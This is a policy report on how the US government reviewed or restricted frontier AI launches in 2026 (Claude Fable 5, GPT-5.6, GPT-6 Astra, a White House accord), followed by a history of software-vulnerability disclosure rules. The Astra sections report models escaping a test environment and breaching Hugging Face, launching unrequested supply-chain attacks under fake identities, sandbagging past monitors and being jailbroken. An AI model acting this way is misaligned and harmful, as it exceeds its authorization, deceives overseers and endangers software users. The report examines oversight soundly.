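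Multiple sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the first test case for the executive order. The company had little chance to prepare, because the framework under the order was not due until 1 August. The R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the directive mandatory preclearance, which the order had said it did not create. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* more accurately calls it a post-hoc licensing system, without agreed thresholds or a formal testing process. Customers had already built the model into their products when the directive came, a problem that preclearance would have avoided.

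Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features of a model that concern it and publish them in a temporary category of the export-control list, so that developers could check a model against the list before launch. That would help with a model whose abilities are dangerous in themselves. But Fable's abilities had not changed between 9 and 12 June, so a useful standard would also have to cover weaknesses in the safeguards discovered after release.

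## GPT-5.6, June and July 2026: a launch limited at the government's request

About two weeks after the Commerce Department's order took Claude Fable 5 offline, the White House persuaded OpenAI, without issuing an order, to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave about 20 companies a preview on 26 June and released the model to the public on 9 July. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of launch.

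### From the first previews to the public release

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI had been previewing them to the government for about a month, including in meetings between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the White House in early June. The talks therefore began before the Fable order of 12 June. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve each customer or limit the first group to about 20.

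On 24 June Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose letter had shut down Fable. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. On 25 June The Information reported on a memo in which Altman told employees about the limited launch. Axios then reported that the request had come from ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

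The preview opened on 26 June. OpenAI said officials supported a wider release soon afterwards unless the extra testing raised concerns. It also said it expected to add more companies the following week. It may not have added them, since Quartz (2026) still put the number of companies at roughly 20 at the public launch.

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and citing the June executive order's bar on preclearance. OpenAI announced late that night that it would release the models two days later.

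The preview lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for in his memo. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also planned two more weeks of human attempts to break the safeguards before a full launch. It is therefore hard to say how much of the delay the government caused, because the company might have launched on 26 June if nobody had objected, or it might have chosen a slower release anyway.

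### How the customers were chosen

OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". But Altman told employees in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information that Cybersecurity Dive quotes. OpenAI gave Roytburg and Nolan a third description, saying that it shares names and the government gives feedback.

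"Feedback" could mean that officials saw the customers' names and could raise concerns, while OpenAI made the choice and was responsible for it. It could also mean that officials approved each customer and could block a company that OpenAI wanted to supply. That company would have had no published criteria to meet and nobody to appeal to. Which meaning is right depends on whether OpenAI was free to ignore the feedback. A case in which officials objected to a customer would help show this, but none is public.

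It seems more likely that the government had to approve each customer. Altman was telling his own staff how the preview would work and had little reason to exaggerate the government's control. OpenAI's surprise at having to get each customer approved also suggests this. The softer public wording suited both OpenAI and the government, because the June order does not authorize preclearance and a veto over customers would look much like preclearance. However, a White House official told Axios that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

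Officials had a recent reason to want every customer's name, because they had learned late that Mythos was available to organisations outside their approved list. Checking customers one at a time would have prevented this from happening again, although nobody has given that as the reason for the checks.

OpenAI did not name the partners or say what kinds of organisations they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials favoured companies that run critical infrastructure, large OpenAI customers or firms on good terms with the administration.

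Some people who already had the model may also have lost access because of the request. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quotes a post by Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, saying he missed GPT-5.6 "when we lost access". In the quoted post, he does not say when or why he lost it.

### Thirteen days of testing

CAISI did the additional testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, a source told Axios. CAISI has not published its findings or said whether it tested the models' hacking ability, their safeguards or both. No one in the government has said what result would have counted as a pass.

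CISA is not reported to have taken part in the request, the choice of customers or the tests. It may have been among the unnamed federal agencies that saw the models beforehand. If it did not help choose the customers, the government passed over the agency whose job is to know which hospitals, utilities and banks most need help.

Altman said on release day that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive". Axios quotes no example of a change. The best public evidence of what changed comes from comparing the two system cards, the safety reports OpenAI published with the preview and the full release.

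OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, adds a stricter approach to hacking requests to its list of the most important points. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Because the safeguards also hinder harmless work, users can retry a blocked request on a weaker model. Individuals in OpenAI's access programme for verified defenders must now turn on stronger account security to keep access to its most capable cyber models. The company is also taking steps to restrict access for "high-risk entities" and in "high-risk jurisdictions".

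The corresponding passages of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, contain none of these measures. OpenAI does not attribute any of the changes to the government, though the limits on risky jurisdictions are what one would expect from officials worried about Chinese access to American models.

The tenfold figure is also relative to earlier models, so some of the stricter blocking may have been in place before the preview. In OpenAI's own test, its monitoring system caught 81.6 per cent of high-risk cyber cases in the June card and 80.6 per cent in the July one. If the test cases were the same, OpenAI did not get better at recognising dangerous requests during those two weeks. It may have become more willing to block doubtful ones, which this test would not measure.

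The July card also adds an account of UK AISI's attacks on the safeguards. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits, and they appeared to leave its hacking ability intact. As in its 2025 work with OpenAI, UK AISI had inside help that an attacker would lack. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak the institute reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

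This makes the government's treatment of the two companies look inconsistent. It had forced Fable offline over a narrow jailbreak, after testers had spent weeks without finding a universal one. It then raised no public objection to the launch of GPT-5.6, whose safeguards UK AISI had broken in every round. Officials may have treated the companies differently because OpenAI repaired what testers found, while they believed Anthropic had refused to. They may also not have known about UK AISI's results, or may have relied on better results from CAISI. They have not explained either decision in enough detail to compare the two.

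### Why the government asked, and what OpenAI objected to

The administration has not published its reasons. A source told Axios that the administration intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and it wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards on such models. According to Quartz, a White House official said on the record only that the administration was working with developers on "shared approaches" to the challenges of scaling the technology.

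UK AISI's results support the comparison with Mythos. Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, one more than the newer version of Mythos Preview. But Irregular, which also tested Sol for OpenAI, found its hacking abilities equal to those of GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. Sol discovered serious zero-days in widely used systems, but GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of them. Irregular's findings suggest that the 13-day delay kept fairly little from attackers.

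OpenAI said Sol did not reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

OpenAI argued that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and cyber defenders. The point about defenders rests on its judgement that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out real attacks. If that is right, wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and a delay wastes time defenders could use to fix flaws. OpenAI added that this advantage may shrink as models get better at attacking.

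The argument is fairly weak for these 13 days. Defenders still had GPT-5.5, so Irregular's comparison suggests that they lost little too. The argument is stronger against a permanent process, which would delay every new model, with no limit on how long.

The preview also helped defenders less than Project Glasswing had. It included fewer partners, and OpenAI used it partly to learn whether the new safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

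OpenAI objected to how the government controlled access, not to a staged release or to government oversight as such. In its announcement, it cited its own uncertainty about how people might use Sol as a reason for "a phased release", and in September it called for mandatory national rules.

### Why a request was enough

OpenAI did not reply when Cybersecurity Dive asked why it had complied with a request that was not legally binding. In its announcement, the company had called compliance "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", while it worked with the administration on the framework under the June order. This suggests OpenAI expected a refusal to delay broader availability more than a limited launch would.

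The Fable order is the most obvious reason to expect that. Less than two weeks after sending it, Lutnick was talking to Altman about GPT-5.6. A preview for 20 companies was much better for OpenAI than an order that might have made it withdraw the model from everyone. Nobody has reported that Lutnick threatened OpenAI with such an order, and Axios' source denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed, but Altman would have known about the Fable order even without a threat.

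The risk of losing government business may also have put pressure on OpenAI. President Trump had earlier ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, which showed that a developer could lose the government as a customer in a dispute. But no source says that officials mentioned contracts to OpenAI, and it is a guess that the company had them in mind.

OpenAI also had an interest in the rules that officials were writing that summer. It would have to deal with the finished framework at every later launch, and it had a chance to comment on the draft. Refusing the first request would have started that relationship badly. The launch followed the outline of the June order quite closely, with about a month of previews for officials and then for a group of partners that the government had vetted. The public also had to wait until the government had finished testing, which the order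 does not require.

While Anthropic's Fable was offline, OpenAI could wait without losing customers to it. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, and for the next eight days people could use Fable but not GPT-5.6. OpenAI had already committed to the preview by then, but now had more reason to want it to end quickly.

Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that the government was in effect licensing models without a licensing law. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime, with no consistent rules, since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had earlier called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. That description fits Fable better than GPT-5.6, because officials are not known to have cited any legal power when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. This makes the request harder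 to challenge than the Commerce Department's letter on Fable. An Anthropic customer could ask a court to cancel the letter, but a company that officials kept out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have had no order to contest.

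## GPT-6 Astra and the White House accord, August to December 2026

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-5.6, was much better at hacking, but the US government had a smaller visible role in its release. OpenAI itself slowed the release in August, the administration conducted a voluntary review, and the rollout began on 3 September. Later that month, OpenAI shelved a successor because of its own test results, and six companies signed a White House accord that relies on developers to check themselves.

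### OpenAI's Critical level

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. Critical is the top level for cyber risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the company had rated no earlier model above High.

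A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. A hardened system is one whose owners have added strong protections.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

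This is a company's label, separate from the classified threshold that the NSA applies under the June order. Nobody outside the process can tell which is harder to reach.

After the notice, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including during training. It was already cautious because, in July, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also promised to work with "relevant government agencies" and some AI safety organisations, which it did not name, to test Astra's capabilities.

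On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had built an attack on a hardened browser that let it run commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. Astra scored 100 per cent on an existing exploit benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

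Outside testing had more mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Both sets of results can be right because the targets differed. But the first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's public account describes one browser and one operating system. The designation therefore involved some judgement, and OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious option.

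### Two limits on the launch

OpenAI limited who received Astra first and what most users could do with it. On 3 September it gave the model to organisations in its Daybreak programme for cyber defenders, with other paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* adds that users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan would not get the model.

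OpenAI started the programme with its full cyber safeguards in place and opened advanced security work only to a small group of testers, so the first organisations did not automatically get the strongest cyber functions. It planned to add more defenders through Daybreak Blue, a form of access with fewer restrictions on defensive work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with Daybreak Blue access completed every task in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities.

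Project Glasswing had given defenders a head start by keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Most Daybreak organisations got Astra only days before ordinary customers, so its launch depended far more on the safeguards. OpenAI had strengthened these since GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused only 59 per cent of harmful cyber requests in the company's jailbreak tests, well below Astra's rate. The company warned that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

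### What the US government received

US officials may have heard about Astra before the public did. Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline* reports that Altman planned to meet Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick in late July, as part of an effort to brief policymakers on OpenAI's latest advanced model. The article does not name the model. Astra is more likely than GPT-5.6, which had been on general sale since 9 July, but this is unconfirmed.

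The administration then reviewed the model before release. Altman confirmed this in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) and said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said officials had not raised anything the company needed to change (The Next Web, 2026).

Officials very likely used the framework created under the June order. They had finished it about a month earlier, and Axios describes its terms in the same article as the review. But Altman confirmed only that a voluntary review took place. Neither he nor Brockman is quoted as saying whether the NSA had designated Astra a covered frontier model, which agencies took part, or whether they ran the classified benchmark. It is therefore unknown whether CISA used the model.

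The length of the review is also unknown. The first rollout came 27 days after OpenAI's notice, so officials who received Astra after the notice had less than the 30 days that the order allows, and possibly much less. Axios reported that officials at the 4 August meeting about the framework encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. OpenAI spent most of that month adding safeguards to Astra, and a late submission would have left little time for testing. Apollo Research, a private group that tests models for deception, had a near-final version of Astra for three days. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not strong evidence of how the model would behave, partly because it had so little time.

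No public evidence shows that officials had a say over the early users. OpenAI mentioned sharing partners' names with the government in the GPT-5.6 preview, but neither its post of 1 September nor its *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, mentions this or any other government role. The omission is only weak evidence that officials had no say, because CNBC reported in July that OpenAI would need approval for such lists. The delay seems to have been OpenAI's own decision. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, and no official has claimed to have asked for more time.

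Brockman's remark contrasts with the "many changes" that Altman said OpenAI had made to GPT-5.6. In Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*, Altman adds that OpenAI had defended some of the behaviour that officials questioned, and that he expected the next review to go more smoothly. It may have done so because OpenAI had learned what officials look for, or because officials had less time or looked for less. The Next Web calls Brockman's statement weaker than it sounds. Without published criteria, outsiders can learn very little about the model from a review that ends with no requested changes.

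### Unrequested attacks in UK AISI's tests

UK AISI also had access to Astra before release, and it found a problem. The institute tested whether the model would attack targets that nobody had asked it to attack. It gave Astra simulations of difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses to Astra's actions, so Astra could not reach any real network or software project.

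In some runs Astra attempted a supply-chain attack on open-source software outside the exercise. It invented identities and made useful contributions first, so that the software's developers would trust it and accept its malicious code. OpenAI published an early result in the system card on the day of release. Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly.

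The fuller result came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2 per cent of the simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Astra's rate was probably higher than the earlier 12 per cent because the test had changed, as the institute was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI released the model.

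Neither figure is an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use. OpenAI monitors customers' agents for unauthorised actions and can stop them, and few customers set up an exercise of this kind. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the test would be much weaker evidence of danger. But UK AISI notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

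The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative, because OpenAI's own tests had given the opposite result. The company had set traps in some very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. Partly on this evidence, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, yet in the institute's test Astra went beyond its instructions more than four times as often as Sol. On 9 September OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings. The conflict between the two sets of results is a strong argument for having outsiders design some of the tests.

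A review under the June order could easily miss this problem, because the classified benchmark measures what a model can do, whereas UK AISI was testing what it does without being asked. Brockman's account suggests that US officials either did not run such a test or did not think the result called for a change. OpenAI released Astra despite knowing of the early result.

Even a capability test depends on the model doing its best. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught by monitors built to detect this. There is no sign that it did so in a government test, but an agency that uses a score to decide whether a model is covered would need a way to check that the score reflects the model's full ability.

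### GPT-6.1 Astra and later releases

OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (quoted in Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). UK AISI had found the same general weakness in GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale. OpenAI's explanation gives no figures, so readers cannot tell from it whether the newer model was worse or the company had raised its standard.

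OpenAI appears to have decided on its own to hold back the model. It attributed the decision to its own tests, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports it as the company's choice. RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026), a conservative commentary, mentions the government's voluntary review only as a separate matter. It describes a company holding back a product that its own safety team would not clear, but acknowledges that another company might have lower standards or get the judgement wrong.

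Withholding a model from customers also leaves some of the risk. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants internal development to be safe too but sets an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a government review just before launch would have come too late to prevent that breach.

Business Today reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted access at first. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber functions under its own rules, so a restricted start is not in itself evidence of a government request.

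The role of agencies in later releases is hard to determine, apart from Anthropic's talks with the US government about Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, two weeks before UK AISI reported its Zero Energy results. Those dates do not show whether the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before customers did, or therefore whether the reported White House policy of testing new models first had affected the institute's access.

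### The accord of 29 September

The day after UK AISI published its result, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Internal controls are a company's own procedures, such as rules on who may run a dangerous model and what tests it must pass before release. The directors on the board committee oversee these controls, and the auditor checks them from outside. With Astra, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI paused the work that did not meet its new security rules. But auditing procedures does not test the model itself, so an auditor could have found every procedure in order and still missed the supply-chain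 attacks.

None of these three measures gives a government agency access to a model. The June order gives officials a way to examine one themselves, whereas the accord relies on the company and an auditor it hires. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law sets standards for those audits and punishes false accounts. An AI auditor working under a voluntary accord has no such legal backing, and a company could replace an auditor whose findings it disliked.

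Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI expose the risks of this approach. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out and so has a clear position in the debate, but the concern applies directly to the accord. Directors and auditors rely partly on employees to report when a company breaks its own rules, and employees are less likely to do so if they expect to be fired for it.

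Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and in October he appointed the head of a new White House task force on AI. The main step known to have followed was a meeting on 3 December that set dates for the promised controls. At least some of the controls were therefore not yet in place more than two months after the signing.

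## Meltdown, Spectre and Log4j: when governments learn of secret software flaws

Technology companies had to decide when to tell governments about unpatched flaws long before AI developers began briefing governments about models. American companies mostly still make that decision themselves. China has required companies to report flaws to the government since 2021, and the European Union has required them to report flaws that attackers are already using since September 2026. Early notice can help a government prepare its defences, but its spies can also use an unpatched flaw.

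### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling the maker of flawed software privately and publishing only after a repair or a deadline. Manion (2018), in *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, his written testimony to the US Senate, divides the process into five phases:

1. A researcher or company finds a flaw.
2. The finder reports it privately to the maker or to a coordinator.
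3. The maker confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
4. The maker develops and tests a repair. Everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret until an agreed date, under what the industry calls an embargo.
5. The parties publish the flaw together with the repair, so that users can protect themselves.

The process ends when the repair is in wide use. Finders often set a deadline so that a maker can't leave a flaw unrepaired indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally gives makers 90 days before it publishes the flaw.

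Manion worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a part of Carnegie Mellon University that had been helping with disclosures for 30 years. He considered disclosure largely a solved problem when it involves one finder and one maker. It is much harder when many products share a faulty component. The finder or coordinator should first tell the companies that made the component, then those that build it into their own products. In rare cases they should also tell large service providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government response teams, though every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

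A coordinator such as CERT/CC can find the affected companies, pass information between them and help them publish at the same time. It may decide not to tell a company whose policy would make it publish too early. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, the centre also tries to ensure that the public gets correct information. It has no legal power to make a company fix anything, so it relies on cooperation.

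### Meltdown and Spectre: who knew and when

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in processor design that affected almost every computer made in the previous 20 years. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them in advance. This leaves traces in the cache, a small store of fast memory. An attacker's program can use the traces to work out the contents of memory it should not be able to read, including passwords and encryption keys. The danger was greatest in cloud computing, where different customers' programs share a machine.

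Google's Project Zero told Intel about the flaws in June 2017, as Intel (2018) wrote in a letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A core group of companies began work on fixes, and Intel later gave some computer makers and cloud providers the information they needed to install them. Because the fixes were complicated, Google extended its usual 90-day disclosure deadline to 9 January 2018.

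Google disclosed the flaws on 3 January, six days earlier than planned. Some experts had already noticed that operating system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a critical processor flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018). CERT/CC and US-CERT, the Homeland Security response team whose work CISA has since taken over, learned of the flaws the same day as the public. Intel spoke to US-CERT that day and again on 5 January.

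None of the seven companies that answered the House committee had told US-CERT or CERT/CC about the flaws in advance. The Senate Commerce Committee (2018) then wrote to a larger group of companies, noting that a few Chinese customers had heard about the flaws before the US government. At a hearing in July, the committee's chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had reported contacting the government before 3 January, and that Huawei was among the Chinese manufacturers told early (MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018)).

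Accounts conflict on whether the chip designer Arm told the government about the flaws before the public. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reports Arm's chief marketing officer, Joyce Kim, as saying that the company told some customers within 10 days but did not tell government officials. MeriTalk reports her as saying that Arm told the government before the public but after its customers. Arm may have told officials late in the embargo, but that would not fit Thune's statement about IBM.

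### Why the companies kept quiet

Intel gave Congress several reasons for not telling governments sooner. It said it had told only companies that could help protect users, and that telling others would have increased the risk of a leak without speeding up repairs. It had seen no sign that attackers were using the flaws. It also judged that the risk was low for industrial control systems, which run much critical infrastructure, because most of them do not let an outsider load and run new programs. Intel had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the flaws leaked first.

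Google let the companies whose products had the flaws decide whether to tell governments, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. Manion says companies had cited fairness as a reason not to tell governments, which can be both customers and regulators. A company that sells processors in many countries would have to decide which governments to tell and what to say to the others.

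Intel's point holds for repairs, since US-CERT could not have redesigned a processor. But a response team also has to explain a flaw to hospitals and power companies and help them decide what to do. This was difficult with Meltdown and Spectre because many of the first repairs caused problems. Intel's own updates made some computers unstable, and a Windows update stopped some machines with AMD processors from starting. The first Meltdown updates for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the computer. Manion advised operators of safety-critical systems not to install the updates without significant testing. A few weeks' notice would have given US-CERT time to prepare advice like this before the flaws became public.

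According to Manion, the surprise led many organisations to spend effort on Meltdown and Spectre that they needed for more pressing problems. He knew of no leaks by the government's response teams, and of a few, over tens of thousands of cases, by organisations that CERT/CC had told. Manion had some stake in the argument, because CERT/CC works closely with Homeland Security and the companies hadn't told it about the flaws either. But his account of past leaks is better evidence than Intel's general worry, and Intel had been willing to tell a growing list of customers.

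Intel also planned to brief governments so late, in the last week of the embargo, that the plan was quite likely to fail. Manion said information about the flaws had started appearing in public in November, and he thought a secret this big was unlikely to last through a long embargo. Microsoft had a programme that gave qualified governments five days' notice of new flaws, but notice on that schedule would have arrived on 4 January, one day after the leak.

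Congress did not pass a law in response. Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to consider requiring the government's equipment suppliers to report flaws promptly, but Thune preferred that companies change their practice voluntarily. When researchers found new variants, several companies told the government more than a month before publication. This was an improvement, but it came while both chambers were questioning the same companies about the same flaws.

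### China's 48-hour rule and Alibaba Cloud

China's government published its *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* in July 2021, and they took effect that September. Makers must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. Their other duties include checking suspected flaws and promptly repairing real ones, according to Han Kun Law Offices. Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes the 48-hour deadline as current law.

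Researchers also face limits, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). They may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code for exploiting it. These rules push researchers to tell the maker, which then has two days to tell the ministry. The government therefore usually learns of a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

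The Log4j flaw was the first prominent test of the rule. Log4j is a free software component that records what a program does, and many business systems and web applications include it. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, about a flaw that could give an attacker remote access to a system. According to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*, the ministry learned of the flaw from a third party on 9 December.

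Chen had followed the usual standards of coordinated disclosure, but on 22 December the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not reported the flaw promptly (TechNode's *Regulator suspends cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud* (2021)). According to a post on the developer forum SegmentFault, the company acknowledged that it had not shared the information in time.

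The 48-hour duty did not obviously apply to Alibaba Cloud, because Apache makes Log4j and Han Kun's summary ties the duty to products that a company provides. Cary and Del Rosso infer from the case that people who find flaws in someone else's code apparently have to report them too. The penalty was mild, and no report mentions a fine, but it was a clear warning to other Chinese companies that telling only the software's maker about a flaw was not enough.

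### Whether the reports reach Chinese intelligence

The ministry must pass reports to China's national computer emergency team and to the Ministry of Public Security. Cary and Del Rosso found that the emergency team gives partner organisations access to its database. One is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence agency. Another is a contractor for the Chinese military with links to the hacking of an American health insurer. Intelligence officers therefore have a way to get the reports, but membership lists cannot show which flaws they have taken or used.

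The ministry may not always pass reports on to the companies that could fix the flaws. The emergency team used to publish a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year, but in 2022 it published ten. If the makers had received the reports and issued patches, the flaws should have appeared in the database. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported its own flaws to the ministry but received no reports of flaws that others had found in its products. The drop could have other causes, such as slower patching or researchers who stopped reporting, and one company's experience is weak evidence.

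Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups use more zero-days in the year after the rule took effect and considered the rule a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, states outright that the MSS exploits flaws that people submit to the Chinese government.

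The strongest statistical evidence predates the rule and concerns a different database, which the MSS runs itself. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that this database published some serious flaws unusually late, probably because MSS hackers were using them first. The database has since removed its historical data. By 2023 it had 151 partner companies, and its membership rules imply that together they supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. So the MSS would have a large supply of flaws even without the 48-hour rule. It seems very likely that the MSS can see some of the reports the rule produces, and likely that it uses some of them, but no public evidence traces a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack.

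Cary and Del Rosso also see a possible defensive benefit. If Chinese security companies can read the reports, they can teach their products to detect attacks before a patch exists. The two researchers still advise the United States against copying even part of the system. They argue that CISA could do little with the reports because it does not defend private networks, and that a central store of flaws would attract foreign spies. They add that makers in 2018 and 2019 took only about nine days on average to patch a reported flaw. That is a good argument for ordinary flaws, but it is weaker for cases like Meltdown, where the embargo lasted about six months.

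### The EU's 24-hour duty

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products that contain software. Since 11 September 2026, it has required a maker to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The maker sends all three to a national incident response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

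The duty is much narrower than China's, which applies whether or not anyone is exploiting the flaw. If a company uses an AI model to find a flaw in its own product and has no evidence of an attack, the 24-hour rule does not require it to report the flaw. The rule would not cover most of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had found.

Dozens of security specialists opposed the duty in an open letter in October 2023, while the law was still a draft. They warned that it would give many government bodies a running list of software with unrepaired flaws, which intelligence agencies might use for surveillance and criminals or foreign spies might steal. They asked lawmakers to explicitly forbid using the list for intelligence and to start the deadline only once a fix was available.

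Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but let the team that first receives a report delay passing it to other countries when security requires it. The first notifications also require only general information about the flaw, which limits what a thief could learn from them. And since at least one attacker already knows of any flaw that makers have to report, secrecy protects users less than it did with Meltdown. The objection is still reasonable, because an exploit known to one group is far less dangerous than one that dozens of groups have. The reporting duty is only a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether the specialists were right.

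### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

American agencies also find flaws themselves, and the NSA has reasons both to have them fixed and to exploit them. The government weighs these reasons through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

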